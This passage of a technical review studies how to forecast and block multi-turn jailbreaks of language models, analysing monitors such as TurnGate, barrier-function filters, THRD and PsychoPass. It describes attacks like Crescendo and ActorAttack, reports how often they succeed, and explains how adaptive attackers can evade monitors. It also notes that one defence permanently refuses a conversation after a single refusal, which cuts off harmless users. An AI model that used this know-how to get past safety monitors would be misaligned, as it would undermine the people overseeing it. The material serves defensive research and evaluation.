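| Prompt C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Prompt D | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The first judge's weights rank C higher and the second judge's rank D higher, with no new training in between.

If a judge's weights are unknown, ordinary regression can estimate them from a sample of replies the judge has scored. With 1,000 recorded conversations of ten replies each, training a new probe for a new judge means scoring 10,000 replies, while a few hundred might be enough to fit a handful of weights. Neither approach needs new conversations, so fitting weights saves only judging and training. This saving would matter most if the judges were people.

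### What new weights can't fix

Harm often depends on a combination of features. Suppose a judge counts a reply as a jailbreak only if it is about a dangerous topic and gives working details. One conversation has a single reply with both features, while another has two replies, each with a different one of the features. Without discounting, the two conversations have the same feature sums, but only the first contains a jailbreak. A third feature for the combination would distinguish them, but someone would have to define it before training $\psi$.

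Barreto and colleagues point out that the weighted sum can represent any reward, because the reward itself can be one of the features. But if the judge's score is a feature, the prediction for that feature is an ordinary critic for that judge. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) studies a method that learns one representation for every possible reward, and derives strict limits on when an exact one can exist. So a short list of features works only for harm definitions that can be built from those features, and a later judge might use a different one.

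Setting $\gamma$ to 1 and stopping at the first success makes the sum equal the probability of a jailbreak, but only for one judge. If a lenient judge stops the conversation at turn four, the data omit a success that a stricter judge would have first counted at turn six. A single $\psi$ then can't give the right probability for both.

Moskovitz, Wilson and Sahani (2021), in *A First-Occupancy Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, count only the first visit to each state. *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the definition as

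$$F^{\pi}(s,s')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbb{1}\big(s_{t+k}=s',\;s'\notin\{s_t,\dots,s_{t+k-1}\}\big)\,\Big|\,s_t=s\Big]$$

With $\gamma=1$, this is the probability of ever reaching $s'$. An auditor could predict this probability for each category of harm, but unlike discounted sums, the probabilities can't be added across categories. If one category has a 30% chance of occurring and another has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is between 30% and 50%, depending on how often both occur in the same conversation.

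Whatever the weights, $\psi$ is correct only for the attacker whose conversations trained it. An auditor can partly address this by training a separate $\psi$ for each of several attackers. For a new harm definition, the auditor multiplies each $\psi$ by the new weights and sends the prompt with the highest value under any of them. Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are exact, choosing prompts this way at every turn does at least as well as the best of the original attackers. If the estimates can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the result may fall short by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of up to 0.05, the shortfall could be 1.0, a full jailbreak score, so the guarantee is of little use without accurate estimates.

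### Counting steps to a violation

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested a method closely related to Dayan's on agents. They ran Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 office and programming tasks, with simulated tools and no attacker. In a typical failure, the agent read customer records, wrote a summary that included private data, and emailed it out.

At each step, fixed rules assigned the run so far to one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depended on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 2,375 observed steps to estimate the probability of moving from each level to each other level. A run that reaches "violated" stays there, so the calculation counts a violation once.

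Let $T$ hold the probabilities of moving among the other four levels. The matrix $(I-T)^{-1}$ gives the expected number of steps a run spends at each of them. This is the successor representation for a finite number of states, $M^{\pi}=(I-\gamma T)^{-1}$, with no discount ($\gamma=1$). Multiplying the expected steps at each level by that level's chance of a violation on the next step, then summing over the levels, gives the probability of an eventual violation.

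The estimated probability of an eventual violation was 100% from every risk level, because the model has no level for a finished task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore rely on the probability of a violation within a set number of steps. Within five steps, it was 46.3% from the mild level and 29.5% from the critical level. The mild level had the higher probability because mild steps were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation. The risk level alone left out the type of task, which mattered more than the level itself. Predictions based on a handful of dialogue features could fail in the same way.

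The monitor caught 94.7% of the violations in 72 test runs when it used separate probabilities for each of four kinds of task. It caught them an average of 3.7 steps ahead and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step on its own caught 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs.

But the kind of task may explain nearly all of the monitor's success. Of the 200 runs on data handling and communication tasks, 180 ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the 157 runs on the other two kinds of task. A rule that flagged every data handling and communication run before it started would catch 97% of the violations and wrongly flag 12% of the safe runs. The results therefore don't show that following the risk level predicts violations better than knowing the kind of task.

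The rules also can't account for an email's contents, so some recorded violations may be properly cleaned summaries, as Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge. To apply this method to conversations, someone would first have to define the levels. *ProbGuard* (2025) builds a similar model from yes-or-no facts about an agent's situation. It needs a new set of facts for each domain, and the paper warns that sparse data can make a reachable state look unreachable.

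### Activations as features

Using the target's activations as the features would avoid choosing them by hand. The weights $w$ would then be a linear probe that detects harm in a single reply, and $\psi$ would predict the discounted sum of later activations.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) uses small neural networks to recognise unsafe activations and steers the model away from them. Replacing the five-layer networks with linear probes trained on the same data raised the rate of harmful output from 0.86 to 2.89. Some of what makes a reply harmful is apparently not linear in the activations, so a linear probe may miss it, although the experiment measured steering, not prediction.

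The weights also have to mean the same thing at turn ten as at turn one, and they may not. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on Gemma 3 27B's activations to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions, then tracked the classifiers' scores over a conversation. In a conversation about whether the model is conscious, scores for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but scores for questions about the model's own experience reversed, so the classifier rated the non-factual answers as more factual.

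In a simpler test, the model was told that it was "opposite day" and given a few examples. A classifier for ethical answers also reversed. Adding opposite-day conversations to the factuality classifier's training data didn't prevent the reversals in the other conversations. Replaying a script written by another model caused similar changes, but a science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

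Lampinen and colleagues describe these changes after they happen rather than forecasting them. Their results matter here mainly because a probe with fixed weights, fitted to short conversations, could score late replies the wrong way round. Fitting the weights on replies from every stage of many conversations would reduce this risk. Using features from a separate model that reads the text would also reduce it, since those features don't depend on how the target model represents the text.

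*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to prediction. The axis is a direction in a model's activations that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three open models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

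An embedding of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position moved from the previous reply's. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on where the model was before. Part of this one-reply-ahead prediction may come from recognising the topic, since therapy and coding messages look different and lead to different average positions. The regression also didn't include the previous position, so it can't show directly how much that position matters. If the latest message does matter most, predicting the position three turns ahead largely means predicting what the user will write.

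A second experiment gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then measured where its reply fell on the axis. Each of the 2,750 openings was followed by each of 440 harmful questions. The share of harmful answers after an opening estimates its value to an attacker who has one turn left and picks one of those questions at random. The correlation between position and harm was 0.39 to 0.52, so the position after the first reply accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation in later harm. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Position on the axis therefore helps predict harm on the next turn, but a useful $\psi$ would need other features too.

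### Barrier functions for dialogue

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) trains a model of how conversations develop and uses it to block prompts. The idea comes from control theory, where a barrier function gives a negative score to safe states and a controller rejects any move that would make the score positive.

Their system converts each prompt and reply into embeddings $u_k$ and $z_k$. One network updates a hidden state after each prompt, and another predicts the embedding of the reply:

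$$x_k=f(x_{k-1},u_k),\qquad \hat z_k=g(x_k,u_k)$$

A third network, $h(x_{k-1},u_k)$, scores a prompt before the target replies. Its score is the predicted probability that the judge will call the reply unsafe, minus the probability of the most likely safe rating. The barrier function is the highest score that any plausible next prompt could get, plus a safety margin $\eta$:

$$B_k(x)=\max_{u}h(x,u)+\eta$$

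This resembles $V^{*}$ with one turn left. Nobody can search all plausible prompts, so Hu and colleagues assume in training that the prompts in recorded attacks are the worst ones. Their proof that the target stays safe depends on that assumption, which would not hold against a better attacker.

The network $h$ predicts the next reply, not the rest of the conversation. One part of the training extends this by a turn, applying $h$ to the predicted next state and the attacker's next prompt. But it pushes the score towards "safe" in all but the last few turns, even in attacks that later succeed. A low score at turn two therefore doesn't mean a jailbreak is unlikely later. In one six-turn Crescendo attack, the scores were −0.56, −0.62, −0.001, −0.001, −0.22 and 0.0002. The score became positive only at the prompt that led to the harmful reply, which is soon enough to block that reply but gives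 no warning in earlier turns.

The system worked as a filter on models it had not seen in training. Hu and colleagues trained it on conversations with GPT-3.5. On GPT-4o, with a margin of 0.001, it cut ActorAttack's success rate from 60% to 3.5% and Crescendo's from 56.5% to 26%. *TRACE* (2026) uses the filter as a baseline and calls it the closest published defence of its kind with released code.

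The look-ahead training also seems to help, since adding it lowered attack success by 2.5 to 25 percentage points in all six comparisons across two models and three attacks. But these figures measure how well the filter blocks attacks, and Hu and colleagues don't report how well a score at turn two predicts the outcome at turn six.

The scores can't serve as probabilities either. On Llama 3 8B, raising the margin from 0 to 0.001 cut Crescendo's success rate from 36% to 18%. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 64.5% to 46.7%, because the filter blocked harmless questions. Such a small change can have effects this large only if many prompts, both harmful and harmless, score just below zero.

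Using the networks $f$ and $g$ to simulate several turns ahead without running the target has two problems. An attacker who adapts to the target's replies has to read each reply before writing the next prompt, but $g$ predicts only an embedding. And if the target complies half the time and refuses half the time, $g$ will tend to predict an average of the two embeddings, which may match neither reply. Successor features avoid both problems when harm is linear in the features. They are trained on the prompts the attacker actually sent later in each conversation, and a linear harm score depends only on the average of the later features.

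## Using forecasts to stop a harmful conversation early

The barrier-function filter blocks a prompt whenever its score passes a fixed cutoff. A company that runs a chatbot must also decide at every turn whether to block, whatever risk estimate it uses. It needs to block early enough to prevent a harmful reply, but not so readily that it refuses people who meant no harm.

Suppose a harmful reply is ten times as bad for the company as refusing a harmless user, and let $p$ be the probability that the conversation will end in a jailbreak. If the company could decide only once, it should block when $10p>1-p$, or when $p$ is above 1/11 (about 9%). If we count refusing a harmless user as a loss of 1 and $p$ is 20%, the expected loss is 0.8 from blocking and 2 from letting the conversation run.

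But the monitor can check again at the next turn. If it will catch 95% of harmful replies before the user sees them, the expected loss from waiting is $0.2\times0.05\times10=0.1$, ignoring later false alarms, and waiting is better than blocking now. If it will catch only half, the expected loss from waiting is 1.0, and blocking now is better. The break-even catch rate is 60%. An early forecast is therefore most useful when the monitor often misses harmful replies or can't catch them before the user sees them.

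*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues for stopping the conversation before the model writes the first token of a harmful reply. Someone may log or copy harmful text as soon as it exists, and an agent's reply may trigger irreversible actions. Stopping this early means the monitor can't use any evidence from the reply, so it has to predict at least one reply ahead.

### Forecasting arguments between people

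Researchers who study human conversations faced this problem earlier. They try to predict whether an online discussion will derail, or turn into personal attacks, while it is still civil. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) describes one use of these forecasts, alerting moderators so that they can step in before a discussion gets out of control.

*Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) found that people could predict later attacks with 72% accuracy in a tightly controlled comparison. People and models both misjudged some conversations that looked likely to derail but stayed civil because a participant kept calm or made amends.

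The length of a live discussion isn't known in advance, so the model in *Trouble on the Horizon* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) updates its estimate as the discussion develops. The model first learned how discussions develop from unlabeled data, then used what it had learned to predict derailment. It outperformed earlier systems on two datasets.

Training a model to raise alarms earlier can make its forecasts less accurate. *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2021) tested a change to the training method meant to give more warning time. On high-quality data, warnings came earlier with a small drop in F1, a score that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of derailments caught. On low-quality data, the forecasts became much worse because the training spread the noise in the data. Jailbreak data labeled by an unreliable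 judge could have the same problem.

*Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation* (2025) predicts derailment by generating possible continuations of the discussion, much as a playout does. The method performed well on discussions from Wikipedia and Reddit, although the model often wrote a turn for the wrong speaker.

According to *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026), existing systems raise an alarm whenever the estimated likelihood of derailment is high enough, which ignores the chance that the participants will recover. Kim et al. separated the decision to raise an alarm from the estimate, which substantially reduced false alarms without making the forecasts less accurate. The same reasoning favours waiting in the chatbot example, though the attacker may be trying to mislead the monitor.

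### TurnGate and the first harm-enabling turn

Shen and colleagues built their monitor, TurnGate, for a defender who can hold back a draft reply. At each turn the monitor passes the draft or blocks it, and a block ends the conversation. Let $x_t$ be the conversation up to turn $t$, including the draft, and let $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)$ be 1 if it contains enough information for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal $g$. The first harm-enabling turn is

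$$t^*=\min\{t:\mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\}$$

If the conversation never contains enough information, $t^*=\infty$. TurnGate doesn't know $g$ when it runs, because only the training labels depend on it.

The reward at each turn depends on the monitor's action and on $t^*$:

$$R_t=\begin{cases}u_{\mathrm{ben}} & \text{pass, } t<t^*\\ -c_{\mathrm{miss}} & \text{pass, } t=t^*\\ u_{\mathrm{hit}} & \text{block, } t=t^*\\ -c_{\mathrm{early}}\,(1-\phi) & \text{block, } t<t^*<\infty\\ -c_{\mathrm{fp}} & \text{block, } t^*=\infty\end{cases}$$

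The $u$ terms are rewards, the $c$ terms are penalties, and $\phi$ gives partial credit for blocking an attack early. In the linear version, $\phi=t/t^*$, so a block at turn three receives a credit of 0.75 if the harm-enabling turn is turn four.

To label $t^*$, Shen and colleagues ran an automated attacker against GPT-5.2. After each reply, a judge checked whether the attacker's goal was within reach, and the attack stopped at the first turn where it was. They used 200 harmful goals in chemistry and 200 in cybersecurity, and kept 20 conversations for each goal. They also generated 20 conversations for each of 400 harmless questions that use similar technical terms. The dataset, MTID, has 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless conversations.

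A second model checked that the information was sufficient at $t^*$ and insufficient one turn earlier. Shen and colleagues still describe the labels as estimates, because the correct turn can depend on the judge and on what the attacker already knows.

TurnGate is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3 4B, a small open language model. It first learned from labeled turns, with more weight on those with the largest rewards or penalties. Reinforcement learning on the recorded conversations then scored each decision by the sum of its own reward and later rewards. This stage had no critic because the sums came directly from the recordings.

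The test conversations came from 60 harmful goals and 60 harmless questions that Shen and colleagues had kept out of training. The table compares TurnGate with some of the alternatives. "Missed" means the monitor let the harm-enabling reply through.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks blocked at $t^*$ | Attacks blocked earlier | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
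| GPT-5.2, with the draft reply | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 4B, one label per conversation | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate, supervised stage only | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the attacks in time. Reinforcement learning cut the share of missed attacks by 20 percentage points, but the share blocked too early rose by about 13 points and the share blocked at the right turn rose by only seven. A version trained with one label per conversation missed even fewer attacks but blocked 39% of the harmless conversations.

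The early blocks came about two turns too soon on average, judging from the reported distances. Shen and colleagues penalise them because a user with no bad intent could have written the same text up to that point. But all of these conversations were attacks that went on to succeed, so blocking them early prevented harm. The share of harmless conversations that TurnGate blocked, 16.6%, already measures the effect on harmless users.

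Shen and colleagues also argue that a monitor needs to see the draft reply. This is plausible because the same question can get a vague answer or a dangerous one, but the table doesn't isolate the benefit of seeing the draft. GPT-5.2 caught more attacks from the user's messages alone than with the draft, but it blocked twice as many harmless conversations. The prompts were also different. One was about malicious intent across the requests, and the other was about harmful content in the latest exchange. Comparing TurnGate with a version trained without the drafts would be a fairer test.

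Some of what TurnGate learned is specific to a subject. When trained only on chemistry, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When trained only on cybersecurity, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% for a version trained on chemistry. The specialised versions wrongly blocked 7.1% of harmless cybersecurity conversations and 2.6% of harmless chemistry ones, compared with 16.6% for the version trained on both. Shen and colleagues used only one random seed, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of these gaps. These figures also come from recorded conversations, and an attacker who changed course after each block eventually succeeded in nearly 68% of cases.

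### Do later rewards help?

TurnGate's training looks ahead in one way, because it credits a decision at turn one with rewards from every later turn. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, the paper that introduced the effective horizon, Wei, Lee and Erichson tested whether those later rewards help. They limited the credit for a decision at turn $i$ to its own reward and those of the next $K$ turns:

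$$A_i^{(K)}=\sum_{j=i}^{\min(i+K,\,T)}r_j$$

With $K=0$, only the current turn's reward counts. Seven versions of the model used values of $K$ from 0 to 6, and an eighth used the full return, which includes all later rewards. All eight started from the same supervised model and used the same data, and each still received the whole conversation as input.

TurnGate blocks when its score is above 0.5. At that cutoff, versions with longer windows generally did better. But the versions' scores are on different scales, so Wei, Lee and Erichson then chose a separate cutoff for each one on validation data. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless conversations passed and the credit for attacks blocked. Early blocks earn linear partial credit.

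| Version | Cutoff | Harmless blocked | Attacks missed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full return, original cutoff | 0.500 | 18.2% | 30.6% | 0.644 |
| Full return, chosen cutoff | 0.463 | 22.0% | 22.3% | 0.664 |
| Current reward only, chosen cutoff | 0.343 | 23.5% | 21.9% | 0.661 |

With chosen cutoffs, all eight versions had combined scores between 0.659 and 0.664 (standard deviation 0.16 percentage points). Moving the full-return version's cutoff by less than 0.04 had a much larger effect than changing the window. Changing the window also hardly affected the ranking of turns. The AUC for distinguishing harm-enabling turns from all others was 0.810 with only the current reward and 0.809 with the full return.

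Each version was trained only once, so the experiment can't detect very small differences. But eight runs gave very similar results, so a large benefit from later rewards is unlikely. Other training details seem to matter more. At the original cutoff, this reproduction scored 0.644, while Shen and colleagues reported 0.699. They trained for five passes through the data, and this reproduction used three, which may explain some of the gap.

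The reward design makes this result less surprising. The correct action is to pass at every turn before $t^*$ and block at $t^*$, and the current turn's reward already favours that action. Later rewards would matter if the monitor had to prepare for something the current label doesn't capture. Here the label marks whether the harm-enabling turn has arrived, so the monitor mainly has to learn to recognise that turn.

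The experiment suggests that training for long-range value adds little for a defender who can inspect every draft. The experiment doesn't test whether a forecast at turn two could predict a jailbreak at turn six, and its AUC counts a high score one turn before the harm as an error. MTID can't be used to test such forecasts fully because all its attacks succeed. A forecaster trained on it could learn to tell attackers from harmless users, but not to predict which attackers will fail.

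A forecast could still be useful, since the calibrated monitors miss more than a fifth of attacks at the last moment. In the opening example, if a monitor caught 78% of attacks, it would be better to wait when the risk is 20% but to block when it is 40%.

### Recognising an attacker and predicting success

If harmless users never get a harmful reply, the probability of a jailbreak is a product of two factors:

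$$P(\text{jailbreak}\mid\text{text})=P(\text{attack}\mid\text{text})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attack, text})$$

If a conversation is 60% likely to be an attack, and an attack would have a 10% chance of success, the risk of a jailbreak is 6%. If it is only 20% likely to be an attack, but an attack would have a 90% chance of success, the risk is 18%. Most defences that use the whole conversation estimate something like the probability of an attack and leave out its chance of success.

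Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, add up signs of an attack over several turns without training a model. One prompted check scores the current message $R$ from 1 to 5, another looks for escalation in the history, and a third asks whether the assistant's previous reply might help someone do harm. The combined score is

$$F=R+\Big(1-\frac{R-1}{4}\Big)\sqrt{\alpha h^2+\beta r^2}$$

where $h$ and $r$ are positive if the history check and the reply check raised a flag at the previous turn, and zero otherwise. If the square root comes to 2, a message with $R=2$ gets a score of 3.5, compared with 2 in a fresh conversation. A message with $R=5$ gets 5 either way. Scores that keep rising earn an extra penalty, which is the only forward-looking part, and it is a fixed rule rather than a forecast learned from outcomes.

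On Qwen2.5 7B, THRD cut the success rate of XTeaming from 100% to 4.0% on one set of harmful requests. PROACT, a single-turn defence that Ma and colleagues applied separately at each turn, cut it only to 63.5%. Tempest, an attack based on tree search, succeeded 2.6% of the time against PROACT and 2.1% against THRD. Accumulating evidence across turns therefore matters much more for some attacks than for others.

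The reply check runs after the user has received the reply, so it can only affect the next turn. Ma and colleagues reason that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation. But in the successful TROJail attacks, harmfulness jumped at the final turn, so this check would come too late to stop the harmful reply.

THRD also refuses every later message once it has refused one. Its false refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, rose only from 9.6% to 12.4%, but XSTest uses single prompts, so it can't measure how a permanent refusal affects the rest of a conversation. If the system wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, independently at each turn, it would permanently cut off 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations.

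*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that finds averaging risk across turns inherently inadequate. If one turn has a risk of 0.9 and nine others have a risk of 0.1 each, the average is only 0.18. *Cognitive Firewall* instead uses several separate checks, any of which can block a message or reply.

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Datta and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-written rules with a recurrent neural network that updates an internal summary after each turn. It detected multi-turn jailbreaks with an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for two open guardrail models, and added less than 20 milliseconds of delay. The network is a detector that uses earlier turns to track how the user's intent drifts. Its F1 score doesn't measure how many turns before the harm it raised the alarm.

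The defence in *TRACE*, by Miah, Anika and colleagues, assesses the conversation before answering. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lists signs of manipulation, rates a harmless and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and gives a risk score from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 lead to a normal answer, 3 to a cautious one, and 4 and 5 to a refusal. Across seven attacks, the average success rate was 14.5% with this defence, compared with 74.9% without a defence and 31.4% with the best alternative. The model complied with 93.3% of the requests in tests of excessive refusal.

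Miah and colleagues got the training scores by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assess each conversation up to the current message. A score of 3 means that the conversation is heading in a harmful direction, according to Claude's assessment of the text so far. They did not fit the scores to how often similar conversations later led to a jailbreak.

Two other defences also focus on intent. *Robust Critics* (2026) samples several guesses about the user's hidden goal and uses them to write its reply. One version of *ShallowDefend* is rewarded for refusing when the conversation is an attack and complying when it isn't, and the attack label also depends only on intent.

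### A forecast of which attacks succeed

In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) estimate the second factor. All their conversations are Crescendo attacks, and they predict which ones succeed. They ran 7,525 attacks of up to eight turns against four models, and 69.6% succeeded. They converted each message into an embedding, treated the conversation as a path through the embedding space, and trained simple classifiers on features of the path, such as its length and when it changes sharply.

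The first classifiers had a near-perfect AUC of 0.991, but only because they could distinguish failed attacks from successful ones by length. Failed attacks always ran for eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. Ozmen and Majumdar identified this problem and then used only the first six turns of attacks that lasted at least six turns, which lowered the AUC to between 0.65 and 0.70.

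When the text was shortened further to four turns, the AUC was 0.65, and with two turns it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a detector of harmful content, scored 0.57 with six turns and 0.49 with four, which is no better than guessing. The two-turn result is a forecast because the attacks that succeeded in this set did so at turn six or later.

The forecast is also weak. Even with all six turns, only about 30% of the attacks that the classifiers flagged succeeded, compared with 21.9% of all attacks in the set. Requiring six turns also removes almost nine in ten of the successful attacks, and a monitor couldn't apply this selection at turn two, when it is still unknown whether the attack will last until turn six. Attack success rates against the four target models ranged from 48% to 81% in the full data, so a classifier could gain some accuracy by identifying which model wrote the replies.

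Since every conversation is an attack, the classifier has never had to separate attackers from harmless users. A deployed monitor would need to estimate both factors.

### How many blocked conversations are attacks

Half of the conversations in MTID are attacks, but the share in real traffic is probably tiny. Suppose 100 of a company's million conversations are attacks. If its monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, blocking every flagged conversation would stop 90 attacks and 9,999 harmless conversations, so only about 0.9% of the blocked conversations would be attacks.

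In general, if $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are attacks, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of blocked conversations that are attacks is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Catching all 100 attacks at the same false-alarm rate would raise the share of blocked conversations that are attacks only from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half of the blocked conversations to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%.

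The share of TurnGate's blocked conversations that are attacks depends heavily on how common attacks are. When half of all conversations are attacks, 83% of the blocked ones are attacks. If only 100 in a million were attacks, the same detection and false-alarm rates would reduce that share to about one in 2,000. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because Shen and colleagues chose harmless conversations that resemble attacks. If only 1% of the company's harmless conversations resembled attacks, and TurnGate never flagged the others, about one in 21 blocked conversations would be an attack.

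A second monitor could check the flagged conversations. If it also caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, both monitors would flag 81 attacks and about 100 harmless conversations, so 45% of the blocks would be correct. But two monitors that receive the same text will often make the same mistakes. If the second one also flagged half of the first one's false alarms, only 1.6% of the blocks would be correct.

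The first monitor blocks 111 harmless conversations for every attack it stops, so a flagged conversation has a 0.9% chance of being an attack. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless conversation, as in the opening example, blocking is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 9%. Using this monitor could still be worthwhile if a single successful attack might cause enormous harm. A milder response also lowers the threshold. If a cautious answer were a hundredth as bad for a harmless user as a refusal and stopped attacks just as well, the company should give one whenever the risk is above 0.1%, which includes every conversation this monitor flags.

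## Where the estimates fail and how to test them

These calculations assume that a monitor's error rate is the same in use as in testing. The rate can rise when a different attacker appears, when the developer updates the target model, or when someone uses the estimates to search for the best prompt.

### A different attacker

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much attack success depends on the attacker and target models. They ran four automated attacks across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, using 50 harmful requests and up to 25 attempts at each. For each pair, they kept the success rate of the best attack. They measured each model's general capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test.

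If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the capability gap is

$$\delta=\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For most targets, the logit of the success rate rises in a straight line with this gap, so the success rate itself follows an S-shaped curve. The median line across targets is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate})=1.73\,\delta-0.79$$

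According to this line, when the target scores 40%, an attacker scoring 20% succeeds on 8% of the requests, one scoring 40% succeeds on 31%, and one scoring 60% succeeds on 65%. A value function that perfectly learned the weakest attacker's results would greatly underestimate the strongest attacker's success rate.

A stronger attacker may change how prompts rank, because a prompt that prepares a difficult follow-up is worth sending only if the attacker can write the follow-up. If a stronger attacker instead raised the logit of every prompt's value by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same and adding a constant to the estimated logits would correct them. The study can't show which happens because it measured whole attacks, and only one of the four, Crescendo, is multi-turn.

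Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than the curve predicts. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training. Capability scores therefore can't replace testing the actual attacker against the actual target.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) also found that stronger models made better attackers, in tests where the attacker hid instructions in material that the target read. Attackers can improve without a stronger model, too. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and XTeaming into a new attack that outperformed both on 19 of 21 targets. A value function trained on the two original attacks would probably underestimate how often the new one succeeds.

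### An updated target

The capability curve predicts that an unchanged attacker succeeds less often as targets improve. If the attacker scores 60% and the target's score rises from 60% to 80%, the predicted success rate falls from 31% to 8%.

A newer model isn't always harder to attack, though. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Claude models with the same two attack methods, one based on search and one on persuasion. Together, the methods succeeded in 2.72% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.76% on Opus 4.8 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Persuasion worked almost as well as search against Fable 5.1 but much less well against the other two. A value function trained on Fable 5 would therefore have learned a large difference between the methods that is nearly absent in Fable 5.1.

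Adding a few new conversations to the old training data won't fix this if the value function can't distinguish the new version's replies from the old version's. Suppose 5,000 conversations with the old version have a jailbreak rate of 30% and 500 with the new version have a rate of 10%. The combined rate is 28%, nearly three times the new version's rate.

A small sample of new conversations can reveal a large change in the jailbreak rate. With 50 conversations and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is about four percentage points, so a drop from 30% would be obvious. It takes about 300 conversations for a drop from 30% to 25% to be twice the standard error. Neither sample would show whether the ranking of prompts had changed.

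### Attackers who know about the estimator

Attackers who know about a monitor and can see when it intervenes may change their behaviour to avoid it. If the monitor relies on a feature that successful attacks used to share, attackers have a reason to drop that feature, which then predicts jailbreaks less well. Recorded conversations can't reveal this because the attackers in them never respond to the monitor.

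Kramár and colleagues tested their probes against an attacker model that was told after each attempt whether it had got past the monitor and jailbroken the target. They compared its success rate with the rate expected from the same number of independent attempts, which separates the benefit of feedback from the benefit of trying again. A test of a value function could use the same comparison.

If an auditor trains an attacker to get high estimates, the attacker will learn to find prompts that the estimator overrates, as well as prompts that lead to jailbreaks. This happens even though the auditor controls the attacker and nobody is trying to evade the estimator.

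### Picking the highest estimate

An auditor who only chooses the prompt with the highest estimate has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose eight prompts have the same true value, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the eight will be too high by 0.14 on average.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for it that also covers candidates with different true values. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the estimates, $h^2$ the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ the average highest value among $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If the estimates have no shared bias, the highest one exceeds its true value on average by

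$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

For eight candidates, $\kappa_K$ is 1.42. When all the true values are equal, $h^2$ is zero and $\sigma$ is 0.1, which gives the apparent gain of 0.14. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\sigma$ rises to 0.14 and $h^2$ to 0.5. The chosen prompt then looks 0.20 better than the average prompt but is only 0.10 better. Choosing the highest estimate still helps, but the auditor should expect only half of the apparent gain.

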